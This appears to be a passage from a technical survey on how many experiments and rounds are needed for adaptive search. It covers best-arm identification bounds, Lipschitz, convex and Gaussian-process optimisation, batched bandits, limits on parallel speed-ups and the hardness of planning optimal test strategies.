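$$\sum_a \mathbb{E}[N_a]\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu_a\,\|\,\lambda_a)\;\ge\;(1-2\delta)\ln\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}.$$

Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier (2014), in *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models*, used this inequality to derive an instance-dependent lower bound. For each inferior option, they consider a rival system that differs only in making that option slightly better than the best one. Only tests of that option can distinguish the rival from the true system, so each inferior option needs a minimum number of tests. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the minimum for an option that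 is worse than the best by $\Delta_a$ is $2\sigma^2/\Delta_a^2$ times the right-hand side of the inequality.

Garivier and Kaufmann (2016), in *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence*, sharpened the bound by considering all rivals at once. If the experimenter spends a share $w_a$ of the tests on option $a$, the rival that is hardest to rule out determines how long the experiment takes. The best shares give

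$$\mathbb{E}[T]\ge T^*(1-2\delta)\ln\frac{1-\delta}{\delta},\qquad \frac{1}{T^*}=\max_w\min_\lambda\sum_a w_a\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu_a\,\|\,\lambda_a),$$

where $\lambda$ ranges over all systems with a different winner. They call $T^*$ the characteristic time. The formula has the same form as Chernoff's design, but it ignores rivals that would lead to the same choice.

Suppose there are two options, the noise has standard deviation 1, and the gap between the averages is 0.1. The best plan is to test both equally often. The nearest rival moves both averages to their midpoint, a shift of 0.05 each, so a test provides $0.05^2/2=0.00125$ units of evidence and $T^*=1/0.00125=800$. At $\delta=0.05$ the bound is 2,120 tests. Garivier and Kaufmann also give a simpler and slightly weaker bound, $T^*\ln\frac{1}{2.4\delta}$, which gives about 1,700 tests.

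The fertiliser experiment, with the same effect size and noise, needed only 530 plots because the experimenter knew both candidate averages in advance. Here the two averages could be anything. An experimenter who knew the gap was exactly 0.1, but not which option was better, could fix the number of tests at about 1,080 and be right 95% of the time. Not knowing the averages also removes the benefit of early stopping. Kaufmann and colleagues show that, for two Gaussian options and very small $\delta$, a well-chosen fixed number of tests is as good as the best sequential plan, although choosing that number requires knowing the gap.

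### A thousand options

With Gaussian noise, $T^*$ lies between one and two times $\sum_a 2\sigma^2/\Delta_a^2$, where $\Delta_a$ for the best option is set to the runner-up's gap. Options far below the best therefore add little to the sum.

Suppose there are 1,000 options, the runner-up trails the best by 0.1, the other 998 trail it by 1, and the noise and $\delta$ are as before. An experimenter who tests all options equally often uses 2 of every 1,000 tests on the top two. Telling those two apart takes 2,120 tests, so the total is about 1,060,000. If the experimenter instead divides the tests in the best proportions, the bound is about 7,400 tests: roughly 1,070 of the best option, 1,050 of the runner-up and 5 of each of the others. Measuring all 1,000 averages to a standard error of 0.05 would take 400,000 tests.

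The figure of 7,400 is too optimistic at $\delta=0.05$, because the bound becomes exact only as $\delta$ approaches zero. After five tests each, about ten of the 998 poor options would look better than the best one by luck, and the experimenter would have to test those again. Kaufmann and colleagues cite methods that need a number of tests proportional to the sum of $1/\Delta_a^2$ at any $\delta$, apart from a very slowly growing factor, but the constant of proportionality is large.

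In general, equal testing of $K$ options needs about $K/\Delta_{\min}^2$ tests, where $\Delta_{\min}$ is the smallest gap, and adaptive testing needs about the sum of $1/\Delta_a^2$ over the options, where $\Delta_a$ is the gap for option $a$. By the formulas above, adaptive testing can reduce the number of tests by at most a factor of $K/2$, because the top two options need the same number of tests either way. If all 999 inferior options trail by 0.1, adaptive testing needs about 560,000 tests, more than half as many as equal testing.

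### Track-and-Stop

The best shares depend on the averages, which the experimenter doesn't know. After each test, Garivier and Kaufmann's Track-and-Stop method updates its estimates of the averages, computes the shares that would be best if those estimates were correct, and next tests an option that has fallen behind its share. It also occasionally tests every option, as later versions of Chernoff's rule do, so that it can recover from unlucky early results.

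For each rival to the leader, the option with the best estimate so far, the method measures how much better the data fit the current estimates than the best explanation in which the rival is at least as good as the leader. When the smallest of these differences exceeds a threshold slightly above $\ln(1/\delta)$, the method stops and returns the leader. As $\delta$ goes to zero, the expected number of tests approaches $T^*\ln(1/\delta)$ on every system with a single best option.

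The optimal split of tests can give the second-best option more tests than the best one. If three treatments succeed with probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, the second-best gets 42% of the tests, the best gets 39% and the worst gets 19%.

If two options tie for best, $T^*$ is infinite, because an arbitrarily small change would produce a single winner. Experimenters usually avoid this by accepting any option within $\epsilon$ of the best. *Optimal Best-Arm Identification under Fixed Confidence with Multiple Optima* (2025) covers the case where any of the tied options will do and the experimenter knows how many there are. In this case, a modified Track-and-Stop needs the fewest possible tests for each system as $\delta$ goes to zero.

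The best option often differs from case to case. The right dose of a drug, for example, can depend on the patient. *Active Learning for Stochastic Contextual Linear Bandits* (Brunskill, Karmarkar and Li, 2026) assumes that the payoff is a weighted sum of $d$ known features of the patient and the treatment. Earlier methods took patients as they came and chose only the treatments. Choosing the patients too can reduce the average shortfall from the best possible payoff by a factor of up to $\sqrt d$, so reaching the same shortfall can take up to $d$ times fewer tests, although the worst case doesn't improve. In the paper's experiments on doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, the method needed fewer samples than the alternatives.

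### When the budget is fixed in advance

When a trial has a fixed budget, such as money for exactly 5,000 patients, the goal is to make the probability of a wrong choice as small as possible. The theory for this problem is less complete. The natural benchmark for a given system is an oracle that knows all the averages and fixes the best shares in advance. Its error probability falls exponentially as the budget grows. Qin asked in *Open Problem* (2023) whether each system has a single optimal rate that one algorithm can reach on every system, as Track-and-Stop does when the confidence is fixed.

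Goldberger (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification*, proved that it doesn't if there are three or more options. For every algorithm, there is a system on which its error falls more slowly than the oracle's by a factor of at least

$$1+\sum_{j=3}^{K}\frac{1}{(1+\sqrt{j-1})^2}\;>\;1+\frac{\ln K}{8}.$$

For three options, the factor is 1.17, so the algorithm would need 17% more tests than the oracle to reach the same very small error probability. For 1,000 options, the sum gives a factor of about 5.5.

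The proof uses a family of systems that can all, with bad luck, produce data typical of one baseline system. When that happens, the algorithm can't determine which member of the family produced the data. Testing one option protects against mistaking some members for the baseline but not others, so the algorithm has to divide its budget among the options. The oracle is told which system it is testing, so it can concentrate its budget on the options that help distinguish that system from the baseline.

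With only two options, a single optimal rate exists for Gaussian payoffs but not for yes-or-no ones. For larger $K$, theorists have mostly settled for worst-case guarantees. Successive Rejects, which drops the worst-looking options in stages, matches a worst-case lower bound by Carpentier and Locatelli up to a constant in the exponent. As *Box Thirding* (2026) states that bound, no algorithm can guarantee an error below $\exp(-O(T/(H_2\log K)))$, where $H_2$ is the largest value of $j/\Delta_j^2$ when $j$ ranks the options from best to worst. The factor $\log K$ arises because the algorithm does not know how hard the system is.

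### Searching a continuous space

A chemist who adjusts ten settings at once has infinitely many options, so tests must give information about untested settings. The weakest useful assumption is that similar settings give similar results. A function $f$ is Lipschitz with constant $L$ if its value changes by at most $L$ times the distance between two inputs. Suppose the inputs are points in the cube $[0,1]^d$, and the distance between two inputs is their largest difference in any coordinate (the maximum norm). The experimenter wants an input where $f$ is within $\epsilon$ of its maximum.

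A grid is sufficient. Cut the cube into cells of side $2\epsilon/L$ and test the centre of each. Every input is within $\epsilon/L$ of some centre, so the best centre is within $\epsilon$ of the maximum. For $d=10$, $\epsilon=0.1$ and $L=1$, the cells have side 0.2, with five along each edge, which makes

$$5^{10}=9{,}765{,}625$$

tests.

No deterministic method that answers with a tested input can guarantee this accuracy with fewer tests. Suppose every test so far has returned 0. Each result rules out values above 0.1 only within 0.1 of the tested input, a region with at most $0.2^{10}$ of the cube's volume, so fewer than $5^{10}$ tests leave some input more than 0.1 from all of them. A Lipschitz function can peak slightly above 0.1 there and still be 0 at every tested input. *High Dimensional Optimization through the Lens of Machine Learning* (2021) describes this as a "resisting oracle",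 which puts the optimum in the last cell the experimenter checks. Choosing inputs at random doesn't help much, because the peak could be in any of $5^{10}$ separate places, and a 50% chance of finding it takes about half that many tests.

This is the needle-in-a-haystack problem again, so adaptivity doesn't help here either. Finding a good option is also no easier here than identifying the whole system, because the same grid determines $f$ to within $\epsilon$ at every input. Benning (2025) points out in *A Distributional View of High Dimensional Optimization* that measuring slopes as well as values helps little, because a smooth peak can be hidden just as well and the slopes away from the peak are also zero.

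Functions that fall away clearly from their maximum are easier. Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2021), in *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates*, show that finding a nearly best input and proving that it is nearly best takes a number of tests roughly proportional to

$$\int\frac{dx}{(\max f-f(x)+\epsilon)^d}.$$

This integral resembles the sum of $1/\Delta_a^2$ for separate options. Where $f$ is a gap $g$ below its maximum, one test rules out a cell of width about $g/L$, so the number of tests needed per unit of volume is of order $1/g^d$. If the function falls in proportion to the distance from its peak, the integral grows only like $\log(1/\epsilon)$. If the function is constant, the integral grows like $1/\epsilon^d$, because the experimenter has to rule out a hidden peak everywhere.

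Adaptive methods for Lipschitz functions skip inputs that earlier results have ruled out. Serré, Beja-Battais and colleagues (2024) prove in *LIPO+* that one family of these methods quickly comes to resemble random search as the dimension $d$ grows. *ECPv2* (2025) speeds up the computation of a method whose error already falls at the best possible worst-case rate, $1/n^{1/d}$ after $n$ tests.

### Convex functions

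A function $f$ is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. The slope of such a function at a tested input shows which side any inputs with lower values must lie on. In 1965, Levin and Newman independently proposed always testing the centre of gravity of the region that remains. Each test then rules out at least about 37% of the remaining volume.

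Suppose the values of $f$ span a range of at most 1. Scaling the cube by a factor $\epsilon$ towards the input that minimizes $f$ gives a small copy with volume $\epsilon^d$. By convexity, every input in this copy has a value within $\epsilon$ of the minimum. Once the remaining region has less volume than the copy, some test must have cut off part of the copy. The input tested had a value no higher than any input it cut off, so its value is also within $\epsilon$ of the minimum. For $d=10$ and $\epsilon=0.1$ this takes 51 tests, compared with 9.8 million for Lipschitz functions.

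Exact values alone are almost as good as exact values with slopes. The experimenter can estimate a slope from $d+1$ nearby values, and *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization* (Jamieson, Nowak and Recht, 2012) notes that this kind of method multiplies the number of tests needed by only a small power of $d$. *On Complexity of Model-Based Derivative-Free Methods* (Chaudhry, 2025) proves that a popular family of methods, which fit a simple model to recent values, can match the best known worst-case bounds for methods without slopes.

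Noise makes slopes much more useful relative to function values. Near the minimum of a bowl-shaped function, an input that is off by $x$ has a value about $x^2$ too high. To get within $\epsilon$ of the lowest value, the experimenter must therefore locate the minimum to within about $\sqrt\epsilon$. Moving the minimum by that much changes the slopes by about $\sqrt\epsilon$ but may change the values by only about $\epsilon$. By the two-hypothesis bound, detecting the move takes order $1/\epsilon$ noisy slopes but can take order $1/\epsilon^2$ noisy values.

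Jamieson and colleagues proved that the error after $T$ noisy values can't fall faster than $\sqrt{d/T}$ in the worst case, even for strongly convex functions, which curve upwards at least as fast as some fixed bowl. Shamir (2012), in *On the Complexity of Bandit and Derivative-Free Stochastic Convex Optimization*, showed that the exact order is $\sqrt{d^2/T}$ for functions that are also smooth. For quadratic functions he obtained $d^2/T$, which falls faster as $T$ grows. This is consistent with the bound of Jamieson and colleagues, whose proof also used quadratic functions, because they defined those functions on a region that shrinks as $T$ grows, so every test was close to the minimum. On a region of fixed size, the experimenter can test far from the minimum, where moving the minimum by $\sqrt\epsilon$ changes the value by about $\sqrt\epsilon$. Testing far away works for a quadratic because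 its shape there determines its shape near the minimum, while other convex functions may differ only close to the minimum.

Jamieson and colleagues also studied experiments that only reveal which of two inputs is better. If the answers become less reliable as the inputs' values get closer, as they would under Gaussian noise, the error falls at the same rate in $T$ as when experiments return numerical values.

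### Smooth functions with many peaks

Many real functions are smooth but not convex. Engineers often model them with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Its kernel specifies how strongly the values at two inputs are correlated, and so how smooth the functions are. *Lower Bounds on Regret for Noisy Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Scarlett, Bogunovic and Cevher, 2017) uses the kernel to define a class of functions whose roughness is at most $B$, and studies how many noisy tests it takes to find a nearly best input.

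Their proof hides a bump of height $2\epsilon$. If the narrowest bump that the roughness limit allows has width $w$, there are about $(1/w)^d$ places for it, and checking each takes order $\sigma^2/\epsilon^2$ tests. For the squared-exponential kernel, whose functions are extremely smooth, $w$ shrinks only like $1/\sqrt{\log(B/\epsilon)}$, and the number of tests is at least of order

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\epsilon^2}\left(\log\frac B\epsilon\right)^{d/2}.$$

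For the Matérn kernel, whose smoothness $\nu$ is adjustable, $w$ is of order $(\epsilon/B)^{1/\nu}$, and $(B/\epsilon)^{d/\nu}$ replaces the logarithmic factor. The upper bounds known in 2017 were well above these figures, especially for the Matérn kernel. *Near-Optimal Regret Bounds for UCB-Style Gaussian Process Bandits via Data Thinning* (2026) gives nearly optimal bounds for upper-confidence-bound methods, which favour inputs whose value could plausibly be high.

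The table shows how much each assumption reduces the number of experiments needed. It leaves out constants, so the last column, for $d=10$ and $B=1$, is more informative than the absolute numbers.

| Function and type of outcome | Order of tests needed | Increase when $\epsilon$ falls from 0.1 to 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz, exact values | $1/\epsilon^d$ | 10 billion-fold |
| Matérn with $\nu=2.5$, noisy values | At least $1/\epsilon^{2+d/\nu}$ | Million-fold |
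| Squared-exponential, noisy values | At least $(1/\epsilon^2)(\log(1/\epsilon))^{d/2}$ | 3,200-fold |
| Strongly convex and smooth, noisy values | $d^2/\epsilon^2$ | 100-fold |
| Quadratic, noisy values | $d^2/\epsilon$ | 10-fold |
| Strongly convex, noisy slopes | $1/\epsilon$ | 10-fold |
| Convex, exact slopes | $d\log(1/\epsilon)$ | 2-fold |

### No free lunch

Without any assumption about the function, all methods that never repeat a test perform equally well on average. Wolpert and Macready proved this no-free-lunch theorem in 1997 for finite sets of inputs and values. If all functions are equally likely, the value at each input is independent of the others, so earlier outcomes give no information about where to test next. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016) illustrates this with hill-climbing, which on average would find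 the highest point no sooner than a method that always walks downhill.

The theorem also holds for some smaller classes. Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* explains that, when all functions in a class are equally likely, all methods perform equally well on average if and only if the class is closed under permutation. This means that shuffling the inputs of any function in the class gives another function in the class. The needle class is closed under permutation, but a class of functions whose neighbouring values are similar is not, because shuffling can put very different values next to each other.

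Igel and Toussaint argue that the classes of functions people meet in practice are unlikely to be closed under permutation. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues similarly that real machine learning problems share a lot of structure, so the average over all functions has little bearing on them. Benning adds that training succeeds for models with millions of parameters, even though worst-case bounds would predict failure. He instead studies random smooth functions and proves that, as the dimension grows, the progress of common slope-based methods becomes almost the same from one function to the next.

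These replies show that good methods can exist, but not how good they can be. Everitt and colleagues tested the very general assumption that functions with short descriptions are more likely. They gave each function a probability that halves with every extra bit in the shortest program that computes it. Some methods then beat random search, but under weak conditions no computable method greatly reduces the average number of tests needed to find the maximum. Part of the reason is that describing a needle among $N$ inputs takes only about $\log_2 N$ bits, so the $N$ needles together keep a fixed share of the probability however large $N$ is. Finding a needle still takes about $N/2$ tests on average.

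## How many rounds of experiments are needed

An adaptive experimenter has to pay for experiments and wait for their results. When experiments can run in parallel, the waiting time depends on the number of rounds, so it can make sense to run more experiments in fewer rounds. The number of extra experiments needed varies enormously between problems.

### Parallel search on a line

Suppose a target sits at one of $N$ positions on a line, and each test shows without error whether it lies before some cut. An experimenter who can run $p$ tests at once makes $p$ evenly spaced cuts, which divide the remaining positions into $p+1$ pieces, and the outcomes show which piece contains the target. The number of rounds needed is therefore

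$$\frac{\log N}{\log(p+1)},$$

rounded up. No method has a better worst case. If the outcomes are listed in the order of the cuts, they are always a run of "no" followed by a run of "yes", so a round has only $p+1$ possible results. The counting bound for experiments with $p+1$ outcomes then gives the same number.

| Tests per round | Rounds for a million positions | Tests in all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
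| 3 | 10 | 30 |
| 15 | 5 | 75 |
| 99 | 3 | 297 |
| 999 | 2 | 1,998 |
| 999,999 | 1 | 999,999 |

Raising the number of parallel tests, $p$, from 1 to 999 cuts the waiting time only tenfold, because halving the number of rounds requires squaring $p+1$. If a round takes a week and a test costs \$10, saving the first 18 weeks costs about \$20,000, and saving one more week costs almost \$10 million more.

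This trade-off exists because the experimenter can only make comparisons. If a test could cover any group of positions, 20 tests in a single round would be enough.

### What a second round adds

In group testing, identifying the active items with certainty in a single round takes many tests, because the pools must rule out every inactive item, whichever items are active. With a second round, the experimenter can finish the first without ruling out every inactive item, then test the remaining items individually.

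Suppose 100 of 10,000 items are active, and the experimenter puts each item in each pool with probability 1/100. A pool clears an inactive item if it contains that item and no active ones, which happens with probability $0.01\times0.99^{100}$, or about 0.37%. After 980 pools, about 270 inactive items remain uncleared on average. Testing these and the 100 active items individually in a second round brings the total to about 1,350 tests, and the answer is always correct. A single round needs at least 8,600 tests for the same certainty. Hwang's method needs at most 903, but they must be run one after another. The 1,350 is an average, but De Bonis, Gąsieniec and Vaccaro proved in 2005 that two rounds can also guarantee a worst case of order $k\log(n/k)$, the same order as full adaptivity.

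The second round is just as valuable for finding one large component among $n$ when the rest are small and act as noise. This takes order $\log n$ measurements in a single round and order $\log\log n$ with unlimited rounds. Price and Woodruff (2012), in *Lower Bounds for Adaptive Sparse Recovery*, proved that $R$ rounds require at least order

$$R\,(\log n)^{1/R}$$

measurements, which is close to what known methods achieve.

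Their proof tracks how much the experimenter knows about the component's position. An experimenter who already has $b$ bits of information can concentrate the next measurement on the likely positions, but that measurement still yields at most order $b+1$ bits. All the measurements in a round rely on the same $b$ bits, so a round of $k$ measurements multiplies the information by at most order $k$. If the experimenter divides $m$ measurements equally among $R$ rounds, they end with at most order $(m/R)^R$ bits, and they need about $\log n$ bits. For a billion components, ignoring constants, the formula gives 30 measurements for one round, 11 for two, and 9 for either three or four.

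### Finding the best option in a few rounds

Best-arm identification also needs very few rounds. Agarwal, Agarwal and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Limited Rounds of Adaptivity*, consider $n$ coins, where the coin most likely to land heads beats the next best by a gap of $\Delta$. With unlimited rounds, finding it takes order $n/\Delta^2$ tosses in the worst case at a fixed failure probability. With $r$ rounds it takes order

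$$\frac{n}{\Delta^2}\,\log^{(r)} n,$$

where $\log^{(r)}$ means taking the logarithm $r$ times, stopping at 1. One round therefore multiplies the number of tosses by $\log n$, two rounds by $\log\log n$, and so on.

The extra factor disappears after about $\log^* n$ rounds, where $\log^* n$ is the number of times one must repeatedly take the logarithm, starting from $n$, before the result is at most 1. In base 2, taking logarithms turns 65,536 into 16, then 4, then 2, then 1, so $\log^* 65{,}536=4$. It is at most 5 for every number up to $2^{65{,}536}$, which has almost 20,000 digits. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that five rounds are enough for any realistic input. Earlier methods with the same worst-case number of tosses needed on the order of $\log n$ rounds, typically because they discarded half of the coins in each round.

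In the first round, their method tosses each coin so few times that many poor coins look good. This does no harm as long as the best coin survives and most poor ones are discarded. In each later round, fewer coins remain, so the method can toss each one more often and discard a larger fraction of them.

At practical sizes, two rounds may be better than five. With 65,536 coins, $\Delta=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the method's formulas give 212 million tosses for one round and 115 million for two. A third round would raise the total to 131 million, because the remaining logarithm is already small and the tosses needed for confidence outweigh it. The method also requires a lower bound on $\Delta$ in advance.

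To prove that this many rounds are necessary, Agarwal and colleagues remove one round at a time. If the first round has too few tosses, its outcomes give little information about which coin is best, and a large group of candidates remains. Nearly the same problem must then be solved on that group in the remaining $r-1$ rounds. Repeating the argument leaves a single round, where Fano's inequality gives the factor of $\log n$.

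Peng and Yang (2026), in *Feedback Rounds and Query Costs in Sparse Product Pure Exploration*, find a similar pattern when each test combines several adjustments. Imagine a machine with $K$ dials, each with a baseline and $m$ other settings. At most $s$ dials matter. A test moves at most $b$ dials away from the baseline and returns the sum of their effects plus noise of size $\sigma$. The experimenter wants to set all the dials with a total loss of at most $\epsilon$. When $K=s^2$ and $s$ is large, the number of tests with $B$ rounds is of order

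$$\frac{Km}{b}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2s^2}{\epsilon^2}\cdot\max\left\{L_{B-1}(\ln(es)),\ \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{s}\right\},$$

where $L_j$ takes the logarithm $j$ times, stopping at 1. For $s=256$, the first term in the brackets is 6.5 for one round, 1.9 for two and 1 from the third round on. The second term is the cost of confidence, which no number of rounds reduces, but at this size it exceeds 1 only if $\delta$ is below $e^{-256}$. An experimenter who fixes the order of the tests in advance and only chooses when to stop does no better, in order of magnitude, than with a single round.

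In Peng and Yang's simulations with $s=64$, four rounds found a good enough setting in 1,070 of 1,200 cases. Two rounds with the same number of tests did so in 779. A plan that tested dials only in combination did better, succeeding in 1,199 cases, although it moved 32% more dials in total. The work is a recent preprint, and Peng and Yang disclose that ChatGPT helped with the derivations and the simulations.

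### Earning while learning

A doctor who tests treatments on patients also cares how the patients in the trial fare. Regret is the total payoff lost over $T$ patients compared with giving everyone the best treatment. Clinical trials treat patients in groups, so *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (2019) studies how many groups, or batches, are needed to keep regret as low as it would be if the doctor could adjust after every patient.

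With two treatments and two batches, the doctor can split the first $m$ patients between the treatments and give everyone else the one that did better. The first batch loses at most order $m$. It reliably detects differences larger than about $1/\sqrt m$, so the remaining patients lose at most about $T/\sqrt m$ in total. The two losses balance at $m=T^{2/3}$. With a million patients, the first batch should have about 10,000 and the regret is of order 10,000. A third batch adds an intermediate stage and lowers the exponent from 2/3 to 4/7. With $M$ batches, the worst-case regret is of order

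$$T^{1/(2-2^{1-M})},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors and the number of treatments. For a million patients this is about 2,700 with three batches, 1,600 with four and 1,000 with unlimited batches. Order $\log\log T$ batches are therefore enough, and also necessary, to match full adaptivity in the worst case. Choosing the batch sizes during the trial does not change this.

Matching the lowest regret for each particular pair of treatments takes about $\log T$ batches. A fully adaptive doctor soon stops using a treatment that is clearly worse, but a doctor with few batches has to make the first batch large enough to detect small differences too.

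### Hidden layers

Sometimes the experimenter can't tell which test would be useful next until the results of the last round are in. Take a combination lock with ten steps and ten possible actions at each step. With ten copies of the lock, an experimenter who can see how far they have got can try all ten actions for the next step at once and open it in ten rounds. With 1,000 copies, they can try every sequence of three actions at once and need only four rounds. Parallel tests help here because each step has only ten candidates, few enough to test several steps ahead.

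Guessing ahead doesn't work if each step has exponentially many candidates. In 1994, Arkadi Nemirovski used this to show that parallel tests barely help minimize some convex functions. *Complexity of Highly Parallel Non-Smooth Convex Optimization* (Bubeck, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) explains his construction for inputs in a $d$-dimensional ball of radius 1, where each test returns the function's value and slope. With one test at a time, gradient descent, which repeatedly steps downhill, gets within $\epsilon$ of the minimum after order $1/\epsilon^2$ tests. No method improves on this order as long as $1/\epsilon^2$ is below about $d$.

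Nemirovski's function hides $N$ random directions $v_1,\dots,v_N$, all perpendicular to one another:

$$f(x)=\max_i\,(v_i\cdot x-i\gamma).$$

Its minimum is at most $-1/\sqrt N$, because it is at or below that value at the point that goes equally far against every direction. The experimenter has to know all the directions to find this point. In high dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any point chosen without knowledge of it. Suppose the experimenter knows $v_1,\dots,v_{i-1}$ and runs a round of tests whose number is at most polynomial in $d$. If $\gamma$ is of order $\sqrt{\log d/d}$, then $v_j\cdot x$ is almost certainly between $-\gamma/2$ and $\gamma/2$ for every unknown $v_j$ and every test $x$. The term $-j\gamma$ then keeps the value for each later direction below the value for $v_i$, so the later directions don't affect any outcome and the round can reveal only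 $v_i$.

After $N-1$ rounds, the last direction is still unknown, so the value at any answer is at least about $-(N+1)\gamma$. The error is therefore of order $1/\sqrt N$, and reducing it to $\epsilon$ takes order $1/\epsilon^2$ rounds, as many as with one test at a time. This argument requires $N\gamma$ to be well below $1/\sqrt N$, so it holds only up to about $d^{1/3}$ rounds.

Nemirovski's theorem measures the distance between two points by their largest difference in any coordinate. Balkanski and Singer (2018), in *Parallelization does not Accelerate Convex Optimization*, used a similar construction to prove the version for ordinary distance before they knew of his work. They also cite their earlier result that, with only one round of randomly drawn tests, reaching even a constant error takes exponentially many of them.

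The number of parallel tests, $K$, enters Nemirovski's bound only through a logarithm. Nie, Shyam and Bullins (2026), in *Bias-Reduced and Parallel Heavy-Tailed Stochastic Convex Optimization in $\ell_p$ Geometries*, state it as order

$$\left(\frac{d}{\ln(2Kd)}\right)^{1/3}\ln\frac1\epsilon$$

rounds. With a million dimensions, raising $K$ from a thousand to a trillion lowers this bound by only 20%.

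Bubeck and colleagues extended the range in which parallel tests don't help from about $d^{1/3}$ rounds to about $\sqrt d$. In a million dimensions, that is from 100 rounds to 1,000 if we ignore constants and logarithms. They added a second function, a "wall", that lies above Nemirovski's at most points and carries almost no information about the hidden directions. A test can then reveal a new direction only if it strays very little from the known ones. Such tests overlap less with the unknown directions, so $\gamma$ can be smaller and more layers fit. Nie and colleagues adapted the wall to other ways of measuring distance, where the limit is between $d^{1/3}$ and $\sqrt d$.

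Beyond $\sqrt d$ rounds, running tests in parallel reduces the number of rounds but requires far more tests. For $d=1{,}000{,}000$ and $\epsilon=0.0001$, again ignoring constants and logarithms, gradient descent takes 100 million rounds and the centre-of-gravity method about 1 million. A parallel method by Bubeck and colleagues takes about 46,000 rounds and nearly $5\times10^{18}$ tests in all. They conjecture that no method needs fewer rounds in this range, and *Closing the Computational-Query Depth Gap in Parallel Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2024) still gives their number of rounds as the best known.

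### Choosing a set of items

Some problems have only a few layers. A submodular function gives each set of items a value with diminishing returns, which means that adding an item to a set never helps more than adding it to a subset of that set. The area covered by a group of sensors is an example, because a new sensor overlaps more with a larger group. Suppose that adding an item never lowers the value, and that an experimenter can test the value of any set and wants to find the best $k$ of $n$ items.

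The standard greedy method adds the most useful item in each round, which guarantees about 63% of the best possible value but takes $k$ rounds. Until 2018, every known method that guaranteed a constant fraction of the best value needed order $n$ rounds in the worst case. Balkanski and Singer then showed that order $\log n$ rounds are enough. Their method adds items in large random blocks. When a block would add too little value, the method discards the items that contribute least, and each such step removes a constant fraction of the remaining items.

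They also proved that, with polynomially many tests, guaranteeing any constant fraction of the maximum value requires on the order of $\log n/\log\log n$ rounds. The proof uses functions that arrange the items in layers, each much smaller than the one around it, with the most valuable items at the core. A large random set contains so many outer items that adding inner ones no longer changes its value, while a small random set contains almost no inner items. The experimenter therefore has to identify the outer layer before any test can reveal the next. For a million items, the lower bound is about 5 rounds and the upper bound about 20, ignoring constants, whereas choosing 1,000 of them greedily would take 1,000 rounds.

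### The same problem on a line and in many dimensions

*Randomized Parallel Complexity of Weakly Convex Optimization* (Liu, 2026) studies a problem where the value of parallel tests depends on the dimension. A weakly convex function may have several valleys, but adding a fixed bowl-shaped function makes it convex. The experimenter looks for a point very close to one where the function's slope is at most a small number $\epsilon$. Let $\rho$ be the curvature of the added bowl, $G$ the function's steepest slope, and $D$ the most by which the starting value can exceed the minimum.

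On a line, the number of rounds with $P$ parallel tests is of order

$$1+\frac{\log(\rho D/\epsilon^2)}{\log(P+1)},$$

the same trade-off as in searching for a position. In sufficiently high dimensions it is of order $\rho G^2D/\epsilon^4$, and no polynomial number of parallel tests improves this order. For $\rho=G=D=1$ and $\epsilon=0.001$, ignoring constants, the search on a line takes about 20 rounds with one test at a time and about two or three with 999. In high dimensions, it takes about a trillion rounds in either case.

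## The computation needed to plan the experiments

Every bound so far is on the number of experiments and leaves out the computation needed to choose them. A short sequence of experiments may exist but take too long to find.

Suppose an experimenter has a list of equally likely hypotheses and a list of noiseless yes-or-no tests, and wants the strategy that identifies the true hypothesis with the fewest tests on average. Hyafil and Rivest (1976), in *Constructing Optimal Binary Decision Trees is NP-Complete*, proved that deciding whether any strategy achieves a given average is NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed strategy in polynomial time, which means the running time grows at most like a fixed power of the size of the problem. A polynomial-time method for finding the best strategy would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows such a method. Most computer scientists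 believe that none exists, an assumption written as P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

The proof starts from a problem already known to be NP-complete, which is to choose triples from a given list so that together they contain every item exactly once. Each item becomes a hypothesis, and each triple becomes a test of whether the true hypothesis is one of those three. The best strategy tests triples that don't overlap, so finding it solves the problem.

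Exhaustive search works only when there are few hypotheses. The best next test depends on which hypotheses remain, so a program can find the best test for each small set of remaining hypotheses first, then use those results for larger sets. The number of subsets grows from about a million for 20 hypotheses to about $10^{30}$ for 100.

### Greedy selection

A simpler approach is to always run the test that splits the remaining probability most evenly. This greedy method, also called generalized binary search, can miss the best strategy because it chooses each test without considering how that choice affects later tests.

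Suppose a machine works with probability 0.94, and otherwise exactly one of its six parts is broken, each with probability 0.01. Test A shows whether the broken part is among parts 1, 2 and 3. Test B does the same for parts 4, 5 and 6, and test C for parts 1, 2, 4 and 5. The experimenter can also inspect any single part. The best strategy is to run A first, and then B if A is negative. If both are negative, the machine works. If either is positive, the experimenter needs at most two more tests to find the broken part. This strategy takes 2.07 tests on average.

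The greedy method starts with C, because C separates 4% of the probability from the rest while A and B separate only 3%. If C is negative, parts 3 and 6 could still be faulty, and no single test covers both. Confirming that the machine works therefore takes three tests, and the average rises to 2.99.

The loss can grow with the number of parts. Suppose a machine has 2,046 parts in two groups of 1,023, and each group has a test that covers all of its parts. Ten other tests cover 1,024 parts, 512 parts and so on down to 2. These ten tests don't overlap, and each takes half of its parts from each group. If every part is very unlikely to be broken, the greedy method uses all ten to confirm that the machine works, when the two group tests would be enough.

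It never does much worse than that. Suppose the best strategy always finishes within $m$ tests, and $n$ equally likely hypotheses remain. Imagine running the best strategy and each time getting the outcome that most of the $n$ hypotheses predict. If at most $s$ of them predict the rarer outcome of any test, the $m$ outcomes rule out at most $ms$ hypotheses. Only one can be left at the end, so $ms \ge n-1$. Some test therefore has at least $(n-1)/m$ hypotheses on its smaller side. The greedy method picks such a test and rules out at least that many, so each test multiplies $n-1$ by at most $1-1/m$. After

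$$m\ln|H|$$

tests, rounded up, only the true hypothesis remains. For a million hypotheses and $m=20$, this is 277 tests.

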